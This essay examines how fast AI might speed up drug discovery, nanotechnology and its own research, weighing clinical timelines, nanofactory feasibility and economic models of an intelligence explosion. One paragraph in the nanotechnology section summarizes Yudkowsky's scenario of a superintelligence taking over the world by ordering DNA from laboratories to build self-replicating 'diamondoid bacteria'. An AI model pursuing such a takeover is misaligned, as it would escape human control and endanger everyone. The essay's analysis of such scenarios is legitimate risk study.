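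LifeSciVC's *Takeda Acquires Nimbus' Tyk2 Autoimmune Program* (2022) dates the first computer search for the drug to late 2011, so approval in March 2027 would come more than 15 years later. That is no faster than usual, since *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) gives up to 15 years as the normal time. The design went fairly quickly. Schrödinger (2024), the software company that worked on it, says the team chose its molecule within two years of switching to a different approach to the target protein.

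Early hopes for computer-aided design were much higher. Nimbus Therapeutics, which developed zasocitinib before selling it to Takeda, initially planned to spend $10 million and have five drugs ready for development in two years. Its chief executive, Keiper (2023), recalls that it had one drug after five years and had spent $50 million, including investment in its methods and other projects.

Zasocitinib is a poor guide to what current AI can do, because its design began long before today's models and relied heavily on physics-based simulations of how tightly a molecule binds. A better test is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. AI helped choose the target protein, and generative AI designed the molecule. DonanımHaber's *Tamamen yapay zeka ile tasarlanan bir ilaç* says Insilico made the drug ready for human testing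 in less than two years, instead of the usual four to five. Saving two or three years of a 12-year process makes it 1.2 to 1.3 times faster.

In a trial of rentosertib, a drug discovered by AI, patients taking the highest dose gained an average of 98 milliliters of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. The trial had only 71 patients, split between several doses and a placebo. The first patient in the Phase III trial received a dose in September 2026 (Insilico Medicine, 2026). This trial aims to enroll 320 people, who will each take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start "under favorable conditions", which means 2029 or 2030.

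Few other AI-designed drugs have reached clinical trials. Bilodeau reports that they have tended to do better than conventional drugs in the first phase, which mainly tests safety, but may not keep that advantage in later phases. AI identified Verge Genomics's drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but the drug didn't get past an early trial. A well-designed molecule does little good if blocking its target doesn't help patients, and researchers usually learn whether it helps only by treating people.

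### Curing most diseases within a decade

Amodei thinks that within his 5-to-10-year period, biologists could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95 percent or more, prevent Alzheimer's disease, and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He assumes that a drug that works very well could get through development in about a year, and that most problems would need only a few attempts.

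The forecast depends heavily on that one-year figure. If trials still took seven years, only drugs that entered them in the first three years could win approval within a decade. If development took one year, researchers could complete about ten rounds of development in the same period.

One year is more realistic for some diseases than for others. A psoriasis drug shows its effect in 16 weeks. To prove that a drug prevents Alzheimer's disease, doctors may have to treat healthy people and wait years to see who becomes ill. Waiting a decade could not confirm that people will live to 150, so Amodei hopes for reliable biological measures of aging. Insilico Medicine reports that rentosertib lowered patients' biological age on six such measures, but nobody has shown that this makes people live longer.

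Amodei's comparison also slightly overestimates what normal progress would achieve against cancer. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year. After a century at that rate, the death rate would still be 13 percent of today's (0.98^100), short of a 95 percent reduction.

Some readers think Amodei is too cautious, and a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *dario amodei machines of loving grace* asks how anyone could be confident that most of his bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. Nobody can be confident of that, but a timetable needs evidence that a particular shortcut works. By late 2026, the two leading drugs each treated one disease without curing it, and neither had been approved. A decade might be enough for many infections and for cancers that respond visibly to treatment, but claims about preventing slow diseases or aging depend on surrogate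 measures that researchers have not yet validated.

### Molecular nanotechnology

Eric Drexler, an American engineer, proposed in the 1980s that tiny machines could build objects molecule by molecule, using mechanical force to position each piece. Such a nanofactory could also build another nanofactory, so the number could double repeatedly. Yudkowsky has imagined a superintelligence using the idea to take over the world. It would email DNA sequences to laboratories, use the resulting proteins to build simple tools, and use those to build better ones, ending with what he called "diamondoid bacteria". Diamondoids are strong, cage-like molecules with the structure of diamond.

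Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, raised two objections in 2001. A machine's "fingers" would be made of atoms, so too few would fit around a reaction to control it. They would also be sticky, because an atom that bonded to one might not come off. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that the enzymes and ribosomes in living cells already assemble molecules without them. The forum post *grey goo is unlikely* reports the complaint that Smalley argued against an unworkable design he had invented himself. It also raises other objections to microscopic replicators. For example, machines made largely of rare elements would run short of them, much as a lack of iron often limits the growth of algae.

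Living cells show that molecular machines can reproduce, but not that anyone can build a diamond version. In *diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the computational physicist titotal (2023) describes scientists' attempt to build one through the Nanofactory Collaboration, which began in the early 2000s. The collaboration planned to place atoms on diamond, build complex structures, and do this on a large scale by 2023, then sell nanofactories by 2030.

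Nearly all of its published work was theoretical. In one study, researchers simulated a tool that carried two carbon atoms to a diamond surface. The atoms bonded to the surface easily, but pulling the tool away took less energy if the atoms came off with it. The tool failed to leave the atoms behind in four of five simulations with a germanium tip, and in every simulation with a silicon tip. The tips could also stick to one another. A later study claimed that the germanium tip worked every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

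The collaboration's only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months because apparently only one group had ever imaged the surface atom by atom. Without such images, the team could not have told whether it had placed an atom correctly. It moved to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing a single pair of carbon atoms.

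titotal estimates that nanofactories are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all. AI would speed this up, but titotal points out that people would still have to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last experiment failed. A machine learning Go can play 100,000 games a minute, while a single high-quality chemistry simulation can take days or weeks, and even that can't replace an experiment.

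Defenders reply that no physical law forbids nanofactories. titotal agrees that nobody has proved them impossible, but adds that this doesn't make them inevitable. Commenters also object that titotal assumes there will be no intelligence explosion, even though such an explosion is what worries Yudkowsky. Others argue that an AI could wait months or years for its simulations, or use engineered bacteria instead of diamond.

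The first step has proved harder than the theorists expected, but that is little evidence of how many experiments the whole project needs. One team working on diamond for ten months is a very small effort, and AI could help organize a much larger one. The 60-year estimate reflects how few people work on the problem as well as how hard it is, so it can't be used to calculate how fast a million AI researchers would make progress.

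### Estimating how hard a technology is

Forecasts about nanotechnology after AGI seldom include such a calculation. Epoch AI argued in July 2026 that researchers have thought hard about how capable AIs might become, but rarely about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a large population of superhuman AIs to develop things like molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AIs could improve very quickly, but doubts that a shortage of skilled workers is all that holds such technologies back. It proposes three steps:

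1. Choose a technology and define it precisely, such as a probe that can land in another star system and build copies of itself.
2. State some assumptions about the AI, including how many workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long they would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Epoch AI answers three objections. People who say others have already done this usually cite forecasts of economic growth, which don't show when a particular technology will arrive, or detailed designs that don't specify what AI can do. Binder's solar design is a rare exception.

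Others object that the future is too uncertain, and Epoch AI responds with examples of successful predictions. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fueled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Epoch AI also cites Arthur C. Clarke, who described a worldwide system of communications satellites about 19 years early. It admits that it chose successes and that a list of all such attempts might look much worse.

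The third objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Epoch AI suggests asking what a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build, since a billion smarter ones could surely do at least as much. If the expert-level AIs couldn't build a technology in a few years, the calculation would show what a superintelligence had to do better, though not that it would fail too.

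These calculations are much better at showing that a design is possible than at showing how long it will take to build. Tsiolkovsky had the right equation, but engineers still needed four decades. The Nanofactory Collaboration also did careful calculations, and they gave no warning that its experimenters would be unable to see the surface. To estimate a date, researchers also need to know how many experiments must run one after another:

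time = number of rounds × time per round

A hundred successive rounds of experiments take about two years if each round lasts a week, and a century if each lasts a year. AI can remove the thinking time from each round, and can reduce the number of rounds if it predicts results well.

The best evidence about how many rounds of experiments a project needs comes from blind tests, in which a model predicts results that nobody has published. If the model predicts them well, as AlphaFold did for protein shapes, researchers can skip many such experiments. A project should also need fewer rounds if teams can test its parts separately, or if the missing discovery could come from combining known facts, as with CRISPR. It probably needs many rounds if its parts work alone but fail together, or if failures keep revealing problems nobody had thought of.

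Past increases in research effort are also evidence. Companies developed COVID-19 vaccines within a year, but four decades of well-funded work on HIV have not produced an approved vaccine, so a shortage of researchers was probably not the main obstacle for HIV. Nanotechnology has never had a comparable test. Several well-equipped teams could spend a few years trying to place carbon atoms on diamond, and the number of new problems they found each year would be much better evidence than another simulation.

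## Whether limits rule out a fast takeoff

Researchers can test many new AI training methods on computers in hours or weeks. AI that took over this research could therefore improve AI long before it improved medicine or manufacturing. Critics of a fast takeoff reply that AI research has limits of its own. Their argument needs three premises:

1. Nothing grows exponentially forever.
2. The limits on AI are near.
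3. They will stop AI before it is far more capable than people.

*exponential ai takeoff is a myth* names five limits on AI progress: computing power, algorithms, training data, the pace of scientific experiments and the unpredictability of the world. It adds that one limit is enough to end exponential growth, so anyone who predicts such growth has to claim there are no limits.

### Ceilings and speed

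A fast takeoff does not require unlimited growth. In the post's example, bacteria in a dish stop multiplying when they reach the edge. Before that, a colony that doubles every 20 minutes can go from a thousand cells to a billion in under seven hours.

The post expects AI to follow an S-shaped curve, which starts out exponential and flattens near a ceiling. On the standard curve of this kind, the time to rise from 1 to 99 percent of the ceiling is

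t = 2 × ln 99 / g ≈ 9.2 / g

where g is the growth rate at the start. The height of the ceiling doesn't appear in the formula. Something that at first doubles every year makes the climb in about 13 years, and something that doubles every month makes it in about 13 months. The first premise is true, but it has no bearing on speed. One commenter on the post accepted the S-curve and expected it to level off far above human ability.

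The case for a nearby ceiling is weakest for algorithms, as the post's author admitted in the comments. The post compares AI training with sorting, where the big improvement came early. Sorting a million items takes about 500 billion comparisons with BubbleSort (1956) and about 28 million with QuickSort (1959), and later methods have added little. But mathematicians have proved that no method based on comparing items can average fewer than about 18 million comparisons. Nobody has proved such a limit for training a neural network. The author also agreed that the brain learns on so little power that "somewhere there must be huge efficiency gains".

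### How much room software has

Davidson and colleagues start their software estimate from the five OOMs between a human lifetime of learning (10^24 FLOP) and an assumed future model (10^29). The version behind their combined totals adds 4 to 10 OOMs for better data and algorithms, which puts the midpoint at 12. They then add the room for better chips and for more of them:

| What improves | Total room |
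|---|---|
| Software only | 12 OOMs |
| Software and chip technology | 18 OOMs |
| Software, chip technology and chip production, with energy captured on Earth | 23 OOMs |
| The same, with all the Sun's energy | 32 OOMs |

The hardware figures rest on generous assumptions. Counting bit erasures more strictly and assuming solar panels on only 5 percent of the land would together lower the figure from 23 to about 20. New factories and power plants also take years to build, so a takeoff within months would have to come mostly from software.

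The software estimate has several weak steps. Davidson and colleagues called their future model "GPT-6" and assumed that it would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. GPT-6 Astra probably used far less than the 10^29 FLOP they assigned to that hypothetical model, since the largest data center of late 2025 could perform only about 10^27 FLOP in three months. If AI can take over research after a training run of 10^27 FLOP, it will arrive sooner but have less room to improve, because it will start three orders of magnitude above the brain's figure instead of five.

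The figure for the brain is uncertain too. Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* estimates the brain's equivalent training compute at 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. A machine might also have to learn what evolution has already built into the brain.

The estimate for the last 4 to 10 orders of magnitude is a judgment about how much better a learner could be than a person, and it comes from a longer paper by Davidson and Houlden. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a commenter complained that the paper spends 40 pages on economic models and simulations without stressing enough how crude its estimates are.

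The least favorable figures at every step give one order of magnitude from the brain comparison (10^27 against 10^26) and four from the final judgment. Together they still make a factor of 100,000, compared with roughly 5,000 between GPT-2 and GPT-4 on Davidson and colleagues' assumption. A critic who rejects the final judgment altogether would be left with a factor of ten. The second and third premises could therefore be true, but the critic would have to show that human learning is close to the best possible.

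Cannell thinks evolution explored the possible designs for intelligence for hundreds of millions of years and kept arriving at similar solutions, which AI researchers have now rediscovered. He argues that a sudden gain of many orders of magnitude would need a radically different design that neither evolution nor researchers had found. He compares this with video games, where programmers soon got nearly everything possible out of each new console, and no engineer could make a modern game run on an old Atari.

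His energy calculation doesn't support this conclusion, because a brain could use energy efficiently and still learn inefficiently. The argument from evolution is better, but evolution was limited to brains that could pass through a birth canal and run on food. Software has also improved by large factors through many small steps. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the training needed to match GPT-2's ability to predict text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

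Cannell has a separate argument against the scenario he disputes, a takeoff within days or hours. He argues that a major redesign requires a new training run. When he wrote, the world had fewer than a million suitable GPUs, which together could perform about 10^26 FLOP a day. If human-level AI took 10^26 FLOP to train and the next level took ten times as much, even an AI that controlled every GPU would need ten days to train the next level.

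The world's stock of chips has since grown more than tenfold, but no developer controls all of it. A site that can perform 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP in three months needs about two months for a run of 10^27, which allows five or six full retrainings a year. Developers can also improve a model without starting again, by training it further or giving it better tools. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* treats delays like retraining time separately from the strength of the feedback. A strong feedback loop can still be slow if each improvement takes months to lead to better research. Retraining time is therefore good evidence against a takeoff in days but weak evidence against one that takes a year or two.

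### When AI does the research

Software research becomes a feedback loop once AI does it. Better algorithms let a company run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find better algorithms. Economists usually describe such research with a model by Charles Jones:

improvement per year = constant × A^φ × (research effort)^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If φ is below 1, each percentage gain in A is harder to find than the last. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers doesn't double their output, because they get in each other's way or duplicate work.

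In 2025 Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth combined the two into a single number for the returns to research:

r = λ / (1 − φ)

The parameter r is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Suppose AIs running on a fixed stock of chips do all the research. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If r is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the problems getting harder, and the next doubling takes less time. If r is below 1, the next doubling takes longer. In Naam's example, where the effort of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, r is 0.5.

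The table shows the effect of r if φ is 0.5 and the first doubling takes one month. Efficiency has recently tripled each year, or doubled every 7.6 months, so a one-month doubling is about eight times the present pace.

| r | Time to gain 3 OOMs (10 doublings) | Time to gain 12 OOMs (40 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14 months | 17 years |
| 1 | 10 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 7.5 months | 14 months |

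The value of r makes an enormous difference over 12 orders of magnitude of improvement, but over three, the starting speed matters more than r. A factor of 1,000 in little over a year might well count as a fast takeoff, even if progress slowed throughout. Showing that r is below 1 would therefore rule out an accelerating explosion but not a large, rapid jump. If r is above 1, it can't stay there forever, because it has to fall as software approaches its ceiling.

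Nobody has measured r well. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cite an earlier study that found r could be above 1, but they call the evidence imperfect and mixed. Such estimates are based on research done by humans with a growing number of chips, so they may not apply when the number of chips is fixed.

### The compute bottleneck

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and large experiments need many chips. With a fixed number of chips, a million brilliant AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. Economists describe this situation with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

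output = (a × K^p + (1 − a) × L^p)^(1/p)

Here output is the pace of software progress, K is compute for experiments and L is research labor. All three equal 1 today. The weight a reflects how much compute matters today, and p describes how well labor can replace compute. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − p), so p = 0 corresponds to an elasticity of 1.

If p is below zero, L^p shrinks toward zero as labor grows, and only the compute term remains. Unlimited labor can then raise the pace to at most a^(1/p) times today's. With a = 0.5 and p = −0.5, the maximum is 0.5^(−2), or 4 times today's pace. With p = −0.2, it is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times.

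| p | Pace with 100 times the labor | Pace with 100,000 times the labor | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 10 | 316 | None |

Epoch AI used this formula to argue that an explosion driven by software alone would fizzle out. It pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labor and capital in American manufacturing, which makes p about −0.4 and the maximum about 6. Tom Davidson answered in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He grants that compute bottlenecks are one of the strongest objections to such an explosion, but thinks p is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. His main reasons are:

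- **The estimates come from a narrow range.** Economists typically observe the ratio of labor to capital changing by about a factor of two. An explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude.
- **Industries adapt.** Over longer periods, measured values of p move closer to zero because companies find ways of working that suit the inputs they have. AI researchers that think fast might reorganize their work in days or weeks.
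- **Researchers could get better as well as more numerous.** In a survey, eight AI researchers guessed that if every employee were as good as the best one, progress would be about six times as fast (the median answer).
- **Experiments get cheaper.** When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability.
- **One good route is enough.** If large experiments are too slow, researchers can try smaller ones, better data or better tools around existing models.

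The fourth reason would change the mathematics most. If efficiency multiplies experiments and AI labor equally, neither falls behind the other, and the question is again whether r exceeds 1. A critic can answer that progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs grow more efficient too, so better algorithms don't increase the number of experiments a company can do at that scale.

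Davidson replies that this "proves too much". Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so fewer experiments near the frontier are now possible, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is good evidence that algorithmic progress doesn't strictly require such experiments. It is weaker evidence about a period with no new chips, because companies were increasing their total compute during those ten years.

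These maximums depend on his assumption that a = 0.5. If companies spend their money efficiently, a equals compute's share of research spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing models went to researchers' salaries. If the other two thirds went to compute, a would be about 2/3, and the maximum would fall from 32 to 1.5^5, or 7.6, for p = −0.2 and to 2.25 for p = −0.5.

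Davidson defines a software explosion as a gain of at least five orders of magnitude (OOMs) in effective training compute in under a year without new hardware. At the recent rate of 3x a year, software gains about 0.48 OOMs a year, so an explosion would require more than ten times the present pace. That is possible if the maximum speedup is 32x but not if it is 7.6x, though 7.6x would still mean 3.6 OOMs a year at first. Davidson puts the chance of an explosion at 10 to 40 percent and calls the numbers very tentative.

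The maximum applies only while the number of chips stays fixed. It rises in proportion to K in the formula, and the world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3x a year. A bottleneck would therefore tie software progress to hardware growth, which would be a serious restriction if Dettmers is right that chips will soon stop improving.

### What the companies' own choices suggest

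Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity for AI research directly. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the companies used more compute per employee. The more strongly they did so, the more easily compute and labor must replace each other:

ln(compute / employees) = constant + elasticity × ln(wage / price of compute)

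Using raw compute, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution between labor and compute of 2.58, which would mean that labor can easily replace compute. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

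In Whitfill and Wu's model, an elasticity above 1 allows a software explosion if φ + λ exceeds 1, which is the same condition as r above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1. Progress would then accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers, which they consider fairly implausible. The two results therefore point to opposite conclusions about whether an explosion could happen.

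The data are too limited to show which of the two results is right. There are only 27 observations, and some of the wages come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, which could badly distort the second result. Another estimate for OpenAI in the same year is that 90 percent of research and development compute went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would have little effect, but a ratio that changed over the decade could bias both results.

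### Broader objections

Some skeptics doubt a fast takeoff for reasons that don't depend on a shortage of any particular resource. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in 2017 that science has been improving itself for centuries, since each discovery provides tools for the next. The number of scientists and their budgets have grown exponentially, but in his view progress has been roughly linear. He also thought intelligence depends on the body, culture and tools around it, so a better brain alone would achieve little.

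His history of science is evidence that ideas get harder to find, and that r may be low. But algorithmic efficiency rose 700-fold in seven years, which is closer to exponential growth than linear. Feedback in science is also very slow, because a discovery made today does little to increase the number of scientists next year. A more efficient algorithm can increase the number of AI systems doing research as soon as a company installs it.

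The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related argument that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and that its supporters haven't provided enough evidence for it. He points to diminishing returns, bottlenecks and physical constraints, the first two of which are claims about r and p. His point about evidence is fair, since supporters can't yet show that r is above 1 or that p is close to zero. It applies less to a jump of a few orders of magnitude in about a year, which doesn't require either condition.

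Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world slowly, because people and organizations take decades to adopt a powerful technology. This view fits a survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. But an AI company can still use its newest model in its own research, even if adoption is slow elsewhere.

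*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI progress might accelerate on tasks with checkable answers, such as optimizing code, but be much slower on work that requires judgment or data from the outside world. Algorithms could then improve explosively while most companies noticed little, which would be consistent with both Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy and the defenders' view of AI research.

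### The feedback loop in 2026

Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors try in the same paper to calculate whether AI's contribution to its own development has become self-sustaining. By this they mean that progress would accelerate with no further growth in human staff or compute. The condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- **The return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency has grown about 3x a year and research effort also about 3x, which gives ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.
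- **The effect of efficiency on ability.** They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Making algorithms ten times as efficient adds about 15 points, which corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5.
- **The effect of ability on research.** This is the least certain of the three. To bring the product above 1, each extra point on the index has to make research at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, more productive.

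They estimate the last number at about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, which makes the product roughly 0.6. The feedback has therefore so far been too weak to sustain an acceleration, but they think it is getting stronger.

They call the calculation very rough, and different published estimates of algorithmic progress change the answer. Keeping growth in research effort at 3x a year gives these thresholds:

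| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3x | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5x | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10x | 2.1 | 7% |

The highest figure comes from a 2026 estimate that covers every stage of training. If that estimate were right, 9 percent would already be enough. Research effort may also have grown faster than 3x, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

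A second estimate of how ability affects research is based on spending. Cunningham and his co-authors multiply the share of the research budget that goes to running AI researchers by 0.15 to 0.3, a range they derive from older studies of how training compute trades off against inference compute. Even at 0.3, running AI researchers would have to take up about half of the budget to reach the 15 percent threshold.

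The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. At $150 an hour, a human researcher costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day. If experiments cost twice as much as researchers, AI's share of the total would be 600 / (600 + 1,200 + 2,400), or 14 percent. The effect on research would then be 2 to 4 percent per point. OpenAI's real salaries are probably higher than $150 an hour, which would make the effect even smaller. This second method is only as reliable as the old factor it uses, but it also puts the feedback below the threshold.

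Companies and researchers have also reported how much AI speeds up their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a change from chatbots that supplied short pieces of code in 2023–2025 to agents that wrote and edited whole files in 2025–2026. By the second quarter of 2026, the company's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model gives a self-reported productivity gain of about four times. A survey of technical workers by METR, a research organization that measures AI abilities, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

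These figures can all be roughly accurate, because writing code is only part of research. If coding took half of an engineer's time and became eight times as fast, the whole job would become 1.8 times as fast by Amdahl's law, which is within METR's range. More lines of code also don't necessarily mean better algorithms, and people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

METR has tested more directly whether AI can make algorithmic discoveries, using a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that a further 1 percent gain took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, including time spent on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models a highly optimized version and budgets of up to $10,000, enough to pay people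 for about a 4 percent gain. The models had made only small contributions by the time of the report.

This test is difficult for AI because people had already found the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks apples. A robot that can reach only the low branches speeds up the harvest until those branches are empty. Similarly, a company that first uses AI agents on neglected code could see a short burst of progress. For the burst to continue, each new model has to find improvements that the previous one couldn't.

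*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls such bursts growth spurts and gives two reasons why they end. Some parts of a program are already close to their maximum efficiency. Code that runs at 50 percent efficiency, for example, can at most double in speed. Other parts may depend on improvements that AI can't yet make. If two necessary processes each use half of the compute and AI eliminates the compute used by one, the whole becomes only twice as efficient.

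In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note on an earlier version of the paper, Cunningham and Whitfill consider several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data and compute. They don't find overwhelming evidence for any of these, and conclude that they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". Epoch AI, whose researchers made the manufacturing comparison, also said in July 2026 that the bottlenecks don't clearly seem strong enough to prevent such an acceleration.

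*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the continuing disagreement to flawed data and models. Cunningham and his co-authors suggest an experiment in which an AI company gives its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labor instead of human labor. The company could also ask its managers, which would be cheaper still, how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling the researchers achieved nearly as much as doubling both, compute would not yet be a serious bottleneck. If it achieved almost nothing, those who expect compute to limit a takeoff would have much better evidence than they have now, at least until researchers found ways to work with fewer experiments.
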